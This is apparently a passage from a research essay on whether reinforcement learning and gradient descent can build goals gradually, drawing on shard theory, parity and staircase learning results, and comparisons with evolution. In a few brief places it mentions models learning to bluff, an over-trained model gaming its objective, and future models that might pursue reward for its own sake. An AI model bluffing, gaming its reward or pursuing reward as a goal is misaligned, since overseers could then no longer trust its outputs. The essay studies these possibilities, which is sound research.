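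The theory also predicts conflict between goals that are active at different times. Interviewing Pope for a podcast in 2023, Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that someone who weighed a fixed value for cookies against a fixed value for fitness would have no reason to do this, since seeing the packet would not change the balance. Hiding it makes sense if the desire for cookies is strong only when they are in view, because a concern for fitness can then act before that desire takes hold. When these people slip, it is always towards the cookies, which is hard to explain unless something in them is aimed at cookies. This is a problem for the single-goal account, in which they want only fitness and sometimes fail to act on it.

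The theory also predicts that which goals are active in a situation depends on the agent's history of rewards. A child who has only ever had juice in kitchens should want it more in kitchens. When asked for falsifiable predictions, Pope said the theory implies that people are not generally anxious around tall sunflowers, because nothing in the usual history of rewards would make them so. He admitted that this, like most of the theory's successes with humans, explains a fact that was already known. It is also weak support, because hardly any rival theory predicts a fear of sunflowers.

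Pope raised a harder case. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, though all their experience of it had been bad. Pope's explanation is that genes provide one mechanism that learns where salt is and another that makes salt attractive when the body lacks it. Filan objected that this is more than reward strengthening whatever came before it. Pope did not think it so different, since in his view the brain is selecting behaviour by a measure of salt instead of a general measure of reward. This is a reasonable account of rats, but it means their past rewards are not enough to predict what they will do. The difficulty is smaller for artificial networks, which don't usually have inborn drives.

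People get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. Udell concedes that shard theory has no good explanation for this either.

Proponents also expect that the pieces of a goal can be adjusted separately. An experimenter should be able to weaken the child's response to red cartons without changing the crying. If the child had a goal slot instead, changing the goal would redirect all of the child's behaviour at once. Turner's group later looked for such adjustable pieces in a network that solves mazes.

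For AI systems in general, Pope predicted that developers would not end up with systems that pursue roughly the same thing in every context, or would find them useless if they did. His example was a language model that developers had trained too hard to sound positive. It turned conversations towards wedding parties, and when it could not, it produced an end-of-document marker and began writing about a wedding party. He is right that nobody wants such a model, but it also shows that reinforcement can produce a tendency that hardly depends on context.

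### What counts as one shard?

Suppose that at five the child drinks apple juice at breakfast, orange juice at her grandmother's and lemonade at parties. Sugar has rewarded all three habits. Whether she has one shard or three depends on how similar the rewards must be to count as one shard, and Pope and Turner's definition does not specify this. Lang accepts that reinforcement learning produces shards in their sense, but thinks the definition is so broad that it yields few surprising, testable predictions about artificial agents. According to Lang, Turner has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

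Drori proposed a way to make the definition precise in a short note published with *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* (2025). Researchers would record each change that reinforcement learning made to the network's parameters, then look for a set of standard changes that could be added together, a few at a time, to roughly reproduce each recorded change. Each standard change would count as a shard, and two rewards would count as similar if they produced the same standard change. Drori calls these choices somewhat arbitrary and expects practical difficulties, because each recorded change contains a number for every parameter in the network. Still, the method would let researchers count shards instead of arguing over the definition, and check whether the shards it found were related to behaviour.

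The number of shards can affect what the agent does. Suppose the child is choosing between the kitchen and the garden. Her juice shard pulls her toward the kitchen with a strength of 5, and weaker shards for sand, sunshine and the neighbour's dog each pull her toward the garden with a strength of 2. If her brain adds up the pulls, she goes to the garden, by 6 to 5. If only the strongest pull counts, she goes to the kitchen. But if the three weaker shards are really one shard for playing outside, with a strength of 6, she goes to the garden under both rules. Shard theory does not specify how the pulls combine, so it does not predict where she will go.

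It is also unclear what a bid does. Pope distinguishes between influences that bring plans to mind and influences that rank plans a person has already thought of, and he told Filan that shards can work in either way. Filan asked whether a single shard could do both. Pope declined to answer because he saw no evidence for preferring one account to another.

### From a reflex to a goal

The baby's tendency to get juice is a single movement set off by a single trigger, while the child with the chair gets juice by whatever means are available. Udell describes both ends of this development, with small shards that only set off a fixed sequence of movements and large ones intelligent enough to negotiate with each other. The account of how one becomes the other is much less detailed. Chaining explains how a tendency comes to cover more situations, but it only produces a longer series of habits, which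 would not enable the child to work out what to do with a chair.

Lang finds it easy to see how reward would build habits, but much harder to see how it would build a search through possible plans. When dragging the chair works, the reward might improve the child's ability to compare plans, or it might just add a habit of dragging chairs to fridges. The habit looks like the smaller change. Many such changes might produce a child who knows a lot of tricks but has no general ability to plan. Carlsmith's point that varied tasks favour general reasoning shows why planning would be valuable once the child had it, but not whether a rudimentary form of it would be rewarded.

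Filan raised his veganism with Pope as a related challenge. He rules out the meat dishes on a menu on principle, regardless of taste, which does not look like a reflex. Pope answered that a state of mind can activate a shard, and that the shard can affect the person's next thought. For example, thinking rudely might activate a shard that steers the person toward kinder thoughts. If so, picturing the inside of the fridge before getting up is a habit that reward can strengthen like any other. It could also help from the start, because looking even one step ahead avoids some wasted trips.

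This is the most promising answer to Lang because it suggests how planning could begin in a weak form that already helps, but it is still only a sketch. Pope's explanation of veganism is less convincing. He suggested that people come to like symmetry among their beliefs, which leads some of them to extend their moral concern to animals, but a liking for symmetry could explain almost any principled behaviour after the fact.

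### From babies to language models

Udell makes confident predictions about reinforcement learning agents and less confident ones about language models, with good reason. A baby's actions affect what it experiences next, so a baby who reaches for cartons gets more practice with cartons. A model learning to predict text gets the same text whatever it guesses. It also gets a correction at every word, while the baby gets only an occasional sip. A language model therefore doesn't start out by flailing, getting a lucky reward and forming a first habit.

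Pope thinks of reinforcement learning as selecting from what the model already does, which may describe later training better. Suppose a model replies to a rude customer with a polite answer 20% of the time, a joke 30% of the time and an insult 50% of the time. If graders approve equally of polite answers and jokes but never of insults, then in the ideal case training leaves 40% polite answers and 60% jokes, in the same ratio as before. In this view, text prediction built all three tendencies, and reinforcement only changed how often each one appears. This kind of selection cannot produce a reply that the model would never have given.

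Further training also may not use the right concept, even when a model already has it. Pope described research on models that had learned from text prediction to represent whether one sentence logically implies another. Researchers then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence implied another. With some sets of examples, the models based their judgements on how many words the two sentences shared, although they still had the better concept. By analogy, a child who has a concept of juice might still form a habit that is triggered only by red cartons.

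Filan asked Pope why shard theorists were not trying to make AI training more like a human childhood, and Pope answered that ordinary methods were already close enough. He said that both brains and language models get most of their abilities from prediction, with "a little bit" of reinforcement learning on top. Reinforcement learning's share of training has since grown. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, became a major new stage of training in 2025. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches. A model may now take many steps of its own before it receives a reward, as the baby does, so shard theory should fit this stage better than it fits text prediction.

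It is less clear whether reinforcement learning builds new tendencies or strengthens old ones. Drori cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that it changes only a small part of a language model, and adds that many researchers expect it mostly to boost or suppress a few existing mechanisms. The finding fits that expectation but does not establish it, because a small change could also connect two existing mechanisms for the first time.

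Language models' apparent goals change from one prompt to the next, which Pope counts as a success for his view. This supports the idea that goals depend on context, but it is little evidence about what reinforcement does, because a model that has learned to continue the writing of many different people will behave differently in different contexts even without ever being rewarded.

In a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but will probably stop doing so as models become more intelligent and reflective. Such models might settle on a single goal, or understand what reward is and pursue it for its own sake. The account of goals growing gradually through reinforcement does not rule this out. A child could learn about her own reward circuit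 and come to want it active, as long as each small step towards wanting this brought her a little more reward than the last.

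## When does a half-formed goal earn credit from gradient descent?

Whether the early forms of a goal earn any partial credit depends on how the score responds to small changes in the network's parameters. If each parameter $\theta_i$ changes by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Gradient descent changes each parameter by $-\eta$ times its slope, so one step changes the loss by approximately

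$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Now take a tendency that grows stronger as the parameters move in some direction $v$ of length 1. Its credit is the rate at which the loss falls in that direction:

$$\text{credit}(v) = -\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A step of gradient descent moves the parameters along $v$ by $\eta$ times this credit, however many parameters $v$ involves. A tendency spread over a million parameters gets the same push as one that depends on a single parameter if the loss falls equally fast along both directions.

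### Three parts, combined in two ways

Suppose the maze agent's pursuit of coins has three parts: spotting coins ($a$), approaching them ($b$) and getting round walls ($c$). Each part is a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (complete). The output $y$ measures how well the agent collects coins, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - y)^2$$

In one agent the output is the average of the parts, $(a+b+c)/3$. In another it is their product, $abc$, so each part is useless without the other two. Both goals come in degrees, and both are spread equally over three parts. But the slopes for $a$ are different:

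$$\text{average: } \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\frac{1-y}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{product: } \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-y)\,bc$$

When every part is at 0.1, the slope is −0.3 for the average and about −0.01 for the product. With $\eta$ at 0.01, one step lowers the loss by 0.0027 in the first agent and by 0.000003 in the second.

The difference adds up over training. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each part grows at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that part. If all three parts start at the same size $s$, they stay equal, and $s$ grows at the rate $(1-s)/3$ for the average and $s^2(1-s^3)$ for the product. The table shows how long each agent takes to bring its parts to 0.5.

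| Starting size of each part | Time for the average | Time for the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.05 | 98 |
| 0 | 2.1 | never |

If the three parts of the product start at 0.01, they take 90 of the 98 time units to reach 0.1, and the output is then still only 0.001. If they start at exactly zero, they never change, because the slope for each part is the product of the other two, which is zero.

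The result changes if training builds some of the parts for another reason. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 0.5 and only $a$ is missing, the slope for $a$ is −0.25, and $a$ starts growing at once. If two parts are missing, none of the three gets any credit.

Networks start from random parameters, so parts at exactly zero are unusual. A very small slope can still be a problem, because training estimates slopes from samples. When each part of the product is 0.01, each slope is about −0.0001. If the slopes for individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, training must average about 100 million examples before the noise in the average is as small as the slope.

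### Rare behaviour under reinforcement

In reinforcement learning the same slow start affects behaviour that the agent rarely tries. Suppose an action with probability $p$ earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The expected reward is then $p$. Let $z$ be the action's logit, the number that sets its probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p)$$

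The rule that strengthened the baby's reach for juice gives the same result. Each rewarded reach produces a change proportional to $1-p$, and a reach happens a fraction $p$ of the time. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) emphasises the first factor, which gives rare actions large updates when they occur, but their rarity outweighs the size of those updates. Under gradient flow, the probability takes about 95 time units to go from 1% to 10%, and only 13 more to reach 50%.

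An action with no chance of occurring gets no credit, however good it is. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches language models to bluff, cites a 2025 result by Mroueh that if the probability of success on a prompt is zero, it stays at zero. Language models give every possible reply some probability, but a reply with a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost certainly never appear when training samples a few thousand replies.

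Learning from examples is much faster than reinforcement. If someone else supplies the correct action and the loss is $-\ln p$, the gradient with respect to the logit has size $1-p$. At a probability of 1%, that is 0.99, compared with 0.0099 under reinforcement, and the rise from 1% to 50% takes 5.6 time units instead of 108. *Ray Interference* (2019) found a related difference in small decision problems, where long plateaus arose because the agent's own behaviour generated its training data and disappeared under supervised learning. Text prediction can therefore make a weak tendency common enough for reinforcement to strengthen it.

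The reinforcement method also matters. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compares several methods by the weight they give to a problem the model solves with probability $p$. A standard method, RLOO, gives it $p(1-p)$. The popular GRPO gives it the square root of that, which is ten times more when $p$ is 1%. But under GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and with 16 attempts this happens 85% of the time when $p$ is 1%. One of the alternatives the paper proposes gives a weight of $1-p$, the same as learning from examples.

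A language model with three billion parameters initially solved 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles. After training, it solved about 80% with the new weighting and 74% with GRPO or RLOO. All the methods did about equally well for the first 150 to 200 steps. The gain came later, from problems that were still hard, so the experiment is not evidence that the new weighting shortens the slow start. When models began at 30% or 40%, the choice of method made no noticeable difference.

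*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) makes the more general point that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards for the model's replies hardly vary, even if the replies are bad. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, but this does not fully solve the problem, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the update. A half-formed goal that changes what the model does without changing its reward gets no credit from any of these methods.

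Random errors in grading matter less. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model reinforcement with an unreliable grader as a kind of natural selection among ways of reasoning. If the grader accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, correct reasoning takes over and the errors mainly slow it down. If the reverse is true, incorrect reasoning takes over. In experiments on programming tasks, they found the predicted boundary between the two outcomes. A weak tendency can therefore grow if it has a small average advantage, even when the grader is noisy.

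### A rule that earns nothing until it is complete

The product earns very little credit at first, but some rules earn none until the last part is in place. Suppose the maze agent must push a lever left or right to reach a coin, but its camera sometimes shows a mirror image and its controls are sometimes reversed. Let $x_1$ be the side where the coin appears (+1 for right, −1 for left). Let $x_2$ be −1 if the camera image is mirrored and +1 otherwise, and let $x_3$ be −1 if the controls are reversed and +1 otherwise. The correct push is the product $x_1x_2x_3$.

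A rule of this form is a parity, because the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of the inputs are −1. If each fault occurs independently in half the mazes, an agent that corrects for the mirror but ignores the controls is right half the time, no better than guessing.

A rule with several requirements is not necessarily a conjunctive goal, because learning only some of them can already make the agent right more often. Suppose the agent should go for a coin only if the coin is real, the door is open and the battery is charged, and each condition holds in half of the mazes. An agent that always goes is right 12.5% of the time. Checking one condition raises this to 62.5%, and checking two raises it to 87.5%. The table shows how often the agent is right as it learns the parts of each rule, in the order given above.

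| Rule | No parts | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go only if three conditions hold | 12.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Push the correct way, with each fault in half of the mazes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Push the correct way, with each fault in a quarter of the mazes | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) uses the contrast between these two kinds of rule to study what natural selection can build. Each generation tries a limited number of small variations on the current rule, and selection depends only on how well each variation performs overall. A class of rules is evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance from any starting point, with the population and number of generations growing only as a fixed power of the number of inputs $n$. Valiant proved that rules requiring several conditions together are evolvable when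 all combinations of inputs are equally common. With about $n^2$ variations to try in each generation, the process needs roughly $n \log n$ generations. Parities, of which there are $2^n$, are not evolvable because either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with $n$.

Valiant's proof also shows that early credit can go to a condition that isn't part of the rule. An agent that always goes for coins would improve from 12.5% to 50% accuracy by going only when the lights are on, even though the rule doesn't involve the lights. In the proof, selection removes such extra conditions once the agent has all the right ones.

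Whether a half-formed goal earns credit also depends on the agent's starting behavior. Under the three-condition rule, an agent that never goes for coins is right 87.5% of the time, and checking one or two of the conditions would not improve its accuracy. Valiant noticed a similar problem with rules that can include negated conditions, since a rule that rejects every case may score well and be hard to improve by small changes.

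These results apply to gradient descent because both processes learn from averages. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model is equivalent to correlational statistical query learning, in which a learner receives only slightly inaccurate estimates of how strongly its guesses correlate with the right answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that a learner limited to statistical queries needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise replies to learn parity. But a learner that examines individual, correctly labeled examples can find the rule quickly by solving linear equations, because it can use information that averaging hides.

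How often each situation occurs can create or remove partial credit. The last row of the table uses the same rule as the row above it, but faults occur in only a quarter of the mazes, and now every part helps. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) makes this case more generally for functions that depend on only a few inputs. Other distributions can remove partial credit. Feldman's later paper, *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), is one of a series of results showing that even rules requiring several conditions are not evolvable if the process must succeed for every distribution of inputs.

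### Staircases

A parity becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains simpler terms that lead up to it. Compare $x_1x_2x_3$ with the staircase

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

A network that learns the staircase one term at a time lowers its mean squared error from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. When the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the error stays at 1 until the network uses all three inputs.

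The steps also make the search smaller. Suppose the three inputs are hidden among 100. Without the steps, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and a wrong set gives no information about which of its inputs are correct. With the staircase, a learner can find $x_1$ among 100 candidates, then the new input in $x_1x_2$ among 99, and then the last input among 98.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity they call the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target adds to the terms before it, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 and $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3. They conjecture that with $d$ inputs and a leap of $k$, gradient descent needs about $d^{\,k-1}$ steps, or about $d$ steps if $k$ is 1. Ignoring constant factors, a product of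 four out of 100 inputs would take about a million steps. Adding the product of two of those four to the target would reduce the leap from 4 to 2 and the number of steps to about 100.

A network of 300 neurons was trained on a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 among 100 inputs. It learned the terms in order, with a plateau before each one and the longest plateau before the last. The proof of the conjecture covers only a subset of targets, two-layer networks, inputs that follow a bell curve and a modified form of gradient descent that trains the layers separately. The conjecture assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs matter, that the network starts from unstructured random parameters, and that each step uses a fresh example. It also excludes certain exceptional combinations of coefficients. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a condition equivalent to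 a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn in about $d$ steps.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) extends the idea to a target made of two neurons, each sensitive to a different direction in the input. The direction midway between the two has a leap of 1, and the direction that separates them has a leap of 2. A network therefore learns the midway direction first and only later separates the two neurons. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies hierarchical staircases, in which each level combines a limited number of pieces from earlier levels, and relates them to what deep networks can learn and shallow ones cannot. *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives a better method than ordinary gradient descent for a version of parity, but the data it needs still grows as $d^{\,r/2}$ for a parity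 of $r$ directions, and no method in a broad class can do better. Staircase versions have a leap of at most 1 by the paper's measure too.

Valiant had a similar explanation for how complex organisms evolve. Selection builds simple rules, whose outputs then serve as inputs to more complex ones, and this can continue indefinitely if each layer is useful by itself. The Avida populations evolved EQU in much the same way. The environment or the training data has to supply the intermediate steps.

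### Progress too small to see

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that gradient descent is better at finding a parity rule than trying possibilities at random. It should have no such advantage if a wrong guess at the parity earns nothing. They trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four inputs hidden among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. Each kind learned the rule in at least a fifth of its runs at some step size. In almost all of the networks, the loss and error hardly changed for most of training, then both fell quickly.

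The networks did not succeed by luck. Random guessing would sometimes have succeeded early, but no network did in a million runs. Runs that started from the same parameters took similar amounts of time even when they saw different examples. The number of steps also grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that depended on how many inputs mattered, rather than exponentially with $n$.

A single neuron can show the mechanism. The neuron has five equally weighted inputs, so it is active when most of them are +1, and it is trained on the product, or parity, of two of them. The first update raises the weights of the two relevant inputs, where the slope has size 0.1875, and lowers the weights of the other three, where the slope has size 0.0625. The neuron cannot compute the parity, but this update already separates the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call the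 difference in size between the two slopes a Fourier gap.

In the table of maze rules, a partial parity earned no credit because each agent made a definite guess. A neuron with weights on every input responds slightly to many combinations at once, including the right one, so it earns some credit. With $k$ relevant inputs among $n$, the gap is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, which is 0.001 for four inputs among 100. The loss falls in proportion to the square of the slopes, so at first the improvement is roughly a millionth of the step size for each weight. This progress is too small to see on a graph of the loss.

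Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer networks can learn parities this way when the number of relevant inputs is even, the weights start from a particular kind of random initialisation, and each batch has about $n^k$ examples. They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies several parts together. As in the $abc$ example, the slope for each relevant weight is the product of the others. With at least three parts and many inputs, this network has an error above 49% for nearly all of its training time.

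A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a goal is getting no credit, and an abrupt improvement in a language model could also come from hidden progress, among other causes. But even with hidden progress, the number of steps needed to learn a parity of $k$ inputs among $n$ still grows roughly as $n^k$, so a parity of ten inputs among 100 would take something like $10^{20}$ steps. In the experiments, the exponent of $n$ increased on larger problems.

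Carlsmith and others have suggested that, with so many parameters, gradient descent may find a way to lower the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in simplified networks that combine their inputs through a branching tree of multiplications. It proves that from any parameter setting that does not yet match the target, even when the target is a parity, there is a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. But the path can be almost flat. Within a small distance $r$ of a point the paper describes as halfway to learning the parity, where the network gives both answers equal weight, the loss can fall by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 16 inputs this is the ninth power of the distance, so moving by 0.1 lowers the loss by no more than about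 a billionth of that constant.

Adding neurons does not necessarily help either, because extra neurons that compute nearly the same function as existing ones contribute little. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) connects the difficulty of learning parity to how much the functions computed by a network's neurons vary, and to how precisely training measures the gradient.

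### Long tasks and easy examples

A language model that works through a problem in many steps may get a reward only for the final answer. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows how to divide that reward among the steps by giving each word or word fragment credit equal to the change it makes in the model's chance of success. A derivation that keeps ruling out wrong answers earns credit repeatedly, while trying answers one by one earns much less until a guess happens to be close to a solution.

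Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, compare a model's chance of success when it takes a given step with its chance when it does not. Training makes the step more likely if the ratio of the first chance to the second is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. When every correct step has a clear advantage, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows as the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponential time, or the model can settle on the wrong steps.

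The ratio depends on the model as well as the task. Suppose a yes-or-no answer is right if all ten steps are right, and right half the time otherwise. If the model gets each of the other nine steps right half the time, taking the first step correctly raises its chance of success from 50% to only 50.1%. If it gets each of them right 90% of the time, the chance rises from 50% to 69%, so the same step earns far more credit. Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model already has every skill it needs and only has to learn when to use each one, without interference between the choices. Their theory is therefore about connecting existing skills, and superposition could make even that harder than they assume.

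Easy examples can supply the missing credit. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that has to follow a chain of links to its end. The network can move along the chain, go backwards or jump to another chain, and it gets a reward only if it finishes at the correct end. On a long chain, an untrained network almost always jumps at some point and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so getting slightly better at one step makes almost no difference to its reward. On a short chain, one better step can decide whether it gets the reward.

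The network provably learns to follow chains of any length if a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of the chain, and the time this takes grows as the square of the length. If every example is long, the network's behaviour stays almost the same for an exponentially long time. The proof concerns a network with one simplified layer that already has a slight bias towards moving forwards. But an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, gave a similar result on arithmetic problems with 15 levels of difficulty. A model trained only on the hardest level solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on all 15 levels raised this to 96.2%, and training on levels 1 to 10 alone still gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

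Developers can also shorten a task by showing the model part of a solution, as in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). In one of its test tasks, a chain of parities, a clue to one relevant input reduces a parity of three inputs to a parity of two. For 100 inputs, that would cut the expected number of steps from about 10,000 to about 100.

### Which goals are like parity, and which are like a staircase?

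A goal resembles parity if its missing parts cancel the benefit of the parts already there. In the maze with faulty equipment, an unnoticed fault turns a correct push into a wrong one about half the time. Most goals people worry about in AI systems do not obviously have this structure. If a chatbot is disposed to please its users but is poor at guessing what they want, it will please them less often, but it won't annoy them exactly as often as it pleases them. Its disposition looks more like the average, or like a rule with several conditions, and small improvements in any part should raise its ratings.

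A goal can also develop gradually if training includes situations where a weak or partial version is enough. A partial tendency to plan ten steps ahead will get credit early if some tasks need only two steps, but may get almost none if every task needs all ten. So whether a goal can develop gradually depends partly on the training data, and two developers training the same network could get different results for the same goal.

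A goal can fail to develop even when training has built most of its parts for other tasks. This can happen when the network's existing behaviour scores well and every half-formed version of the goal scores worse, as with the agent that never went for coins. Some goals don't improve the score even when complete. The delivery robot's attitude to puddles doesn't affect its score in dry weather, and the same may be true of a time horizon slightly longer than the episode.

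The theorems support only limited conclusions about large models. The results against parity show that no method of a certain kind can learn every parity efficiently, but a network whose starting parameters happen to suit a particular parity may learn it easily. A language model begins fine-tuning with an enormous range of features, whereas most of the networks in these proofs begin with random parameters. Most of the proofs also assume that inputs are independent. Words in a text depend on one another, and this dependence can create partial credit for wrong parts as well as right ones.

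A model that reasons in words may also avoid this problem. Gradient descent has difficulty with parity because it learns from averages, but a trained model could read individual examples in its prompt, write a program to solve them as linear equations, and work out the rule within one conversation. It could pursue a complicated plan in the same way, even if training had never rewarded each part of it. Training would still have had to produce the ability to reason and whatever disposition led the model to use it for that purpose.

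Finally, the theorems treat learning as matching a known set of right answers. They do not determine which of two goals a network acquires when both lead to the same graded behaviour. The credit formula suggests a more direct test in a real model. If researchers can find a direction that strengthens a tendency, they can move the parameters slightly along it and measure whether the training loss falls. The result would apply only to that model at that stage of training, because every later step can change the slopes.

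## How far does the comparison with evolved organs hold?

Biologists describe natural selection with slopes too. In quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degrees, a standard equation from the 1970s gives the effect of one generation of selection. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that it is a form of gradient ascent:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W$$

Here $\bar z$ lists the population's average for each trait, and the gradient measures how quickly the logarithm of average fitness $\bar W$ rises as each average increases. $G$ contains how much each trait varies genetically (its variance) and how much traits vary together (their covariance). Suppose tameness has a genetic variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.1 with boldness. If the gradient is 0.5 for tameness and zero for boldness, one generation raises average tameness by 0.2 and average boldness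 by 0.05. Boldness rises although it brings no benefit, much as strengthening one tendency in a network can shift another whose direction overlaps with it.

If tameness had no genetic variance, selection could not change it, however useful it was. Gradient descent doesn't need such variation, because it can change any parameter with a nonzero gradient.

### One score, or a slope for every parameter

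An animal survives or dies as a whole, and its number of offspring depends on its eyes, liver and luck together, so that number cannot be used to identify the gene responsible. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate slope for every parameter.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that this difference matters less than it seems to. They trained networks by mutation. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter, measures the total loss, and keeps or rejects the whole change with a probability that depends on the result. If the mutations are small enough, each parameter $x_i$ changes on average at the rate

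$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

where $U$ is the loss, $\sigma$ is the size of the mutations and $\beta$ measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. This is gradient descent with added noise, although the procedure never calculates a slope.

In the version that keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, a mutation lowers the loss on average by about 0.4 times $\sigma$ times the length of the gradient. In a network with a million parameters, a gradient step as long as a typical mutation would lower the loss about 2,500 times as much. Gradient descent, which uses a separate slope for each parameter, can therefore find many goals that mutation would take far too long to find. But it still does not favor a half-formed goal that has no effect on the loss.

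Grimmer objects that Whitelam's rule for keeping mutations comes from physics, and derives a similar match from population genetics. That derivation holds only for asexual populations. Sexual reproduction can break up a combination of genes that work well together, whereas training carries the whole network from one step to the next. In this respect, a goal with several interacting parts should be easier to preserve in a network during training than in foxes across generations.

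### Lucky changes

Random variation has an advantage over gradient descent where the slopes are zero, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the number of required parts grows. Gradient descent cannot improve the maze agent whose coin-collecting is the product $abc$ if all three parts start at zero. A mutation changes all three at once, and half the time their product is positive, which lowers the loss slightly. With mutations of about 0.1, the product is about 0.001. With ten parts it would be about $10^{-10}$, and in nature chance would outweigh such a tiny benefit.

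Gradient descent also has noise, because it samples examples, but this noise cannot move the $abc$ agent's parameters, since their slopes are zero on every example. Where the slopes on individual examples cancel only on average, the noise does move the parameters and may bring them to a point with a useful slope. Reinforcement learning is more like mutation, since the agent tries varied actions. If one attempt contains every necessary step by chance, the reward can strengthen all of them together, but a long sequence of rare steps will hardly ever occur.

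### What an intermediate has to do

Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to breed, even with a half-formed organ and in competition with others that may have been better off without it. A half-trained network can be useless, and its developers will keep training it as long as the loss is falling. The network that had to turn left lowered its loss by making a left turn more probable, even while it would still have turned right every time. An animal that always turned the wrong way would gain nothing from being less firmly disposed to do so. This difference makes goals easier to learn in text prediction, where the loss depends on probabilities. It helps less in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on what the agent did.

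In another respect, natural selection is more lenient than gradient descent. Animals only have to be good enough to survive, so a change that brings no benefit can still spread by chance. The Avida lineage that evolved EQU took many neutral steps and some harmful ones. Gradient descent doesn't push weights in a direction where the loss is flat, and its average step goes against a harmful change.

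Biologists have disagreed for a century about how much chance contributes to adaptation. Ronald Fisher thought that large populations climb steadily towards higher fitness. Sewall Wright thought that small, isolated groups sometimes drift through a valley of low fitness to a higher peak, and that their descendants then spread. Grimmer notes that many biologists doubt whether natural populations often divide in the way Wright's theory requires. Developers usually put most of their computing power into one large network, so training has even fewer chances to cross a valley this way.

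### Half an eye

Organs can come in degrees, as learned goals do, so a difference in gradedness can't exempt goals from the irreducible-complexity argument. The eye is an example. *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) describes a route from a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue to an eye with a focused lens. The patch has a transparent protective layer, a layer of receptors and a layer of pigment. It first sinks into a cup, which helps to show where light is coming from. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera, and finally part of the transparent material grows denser and becomes a lens. Each small change lets the eye pick out slightly finer detail.

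Nilsson and Pelger divided the route into 1,829 changes of 1% each, in a length, a width or a protein density. To estimate the time, they used a formula for the change $R$ that selection produces in one generation:

$$R = h^2\, i\, V\, m$$

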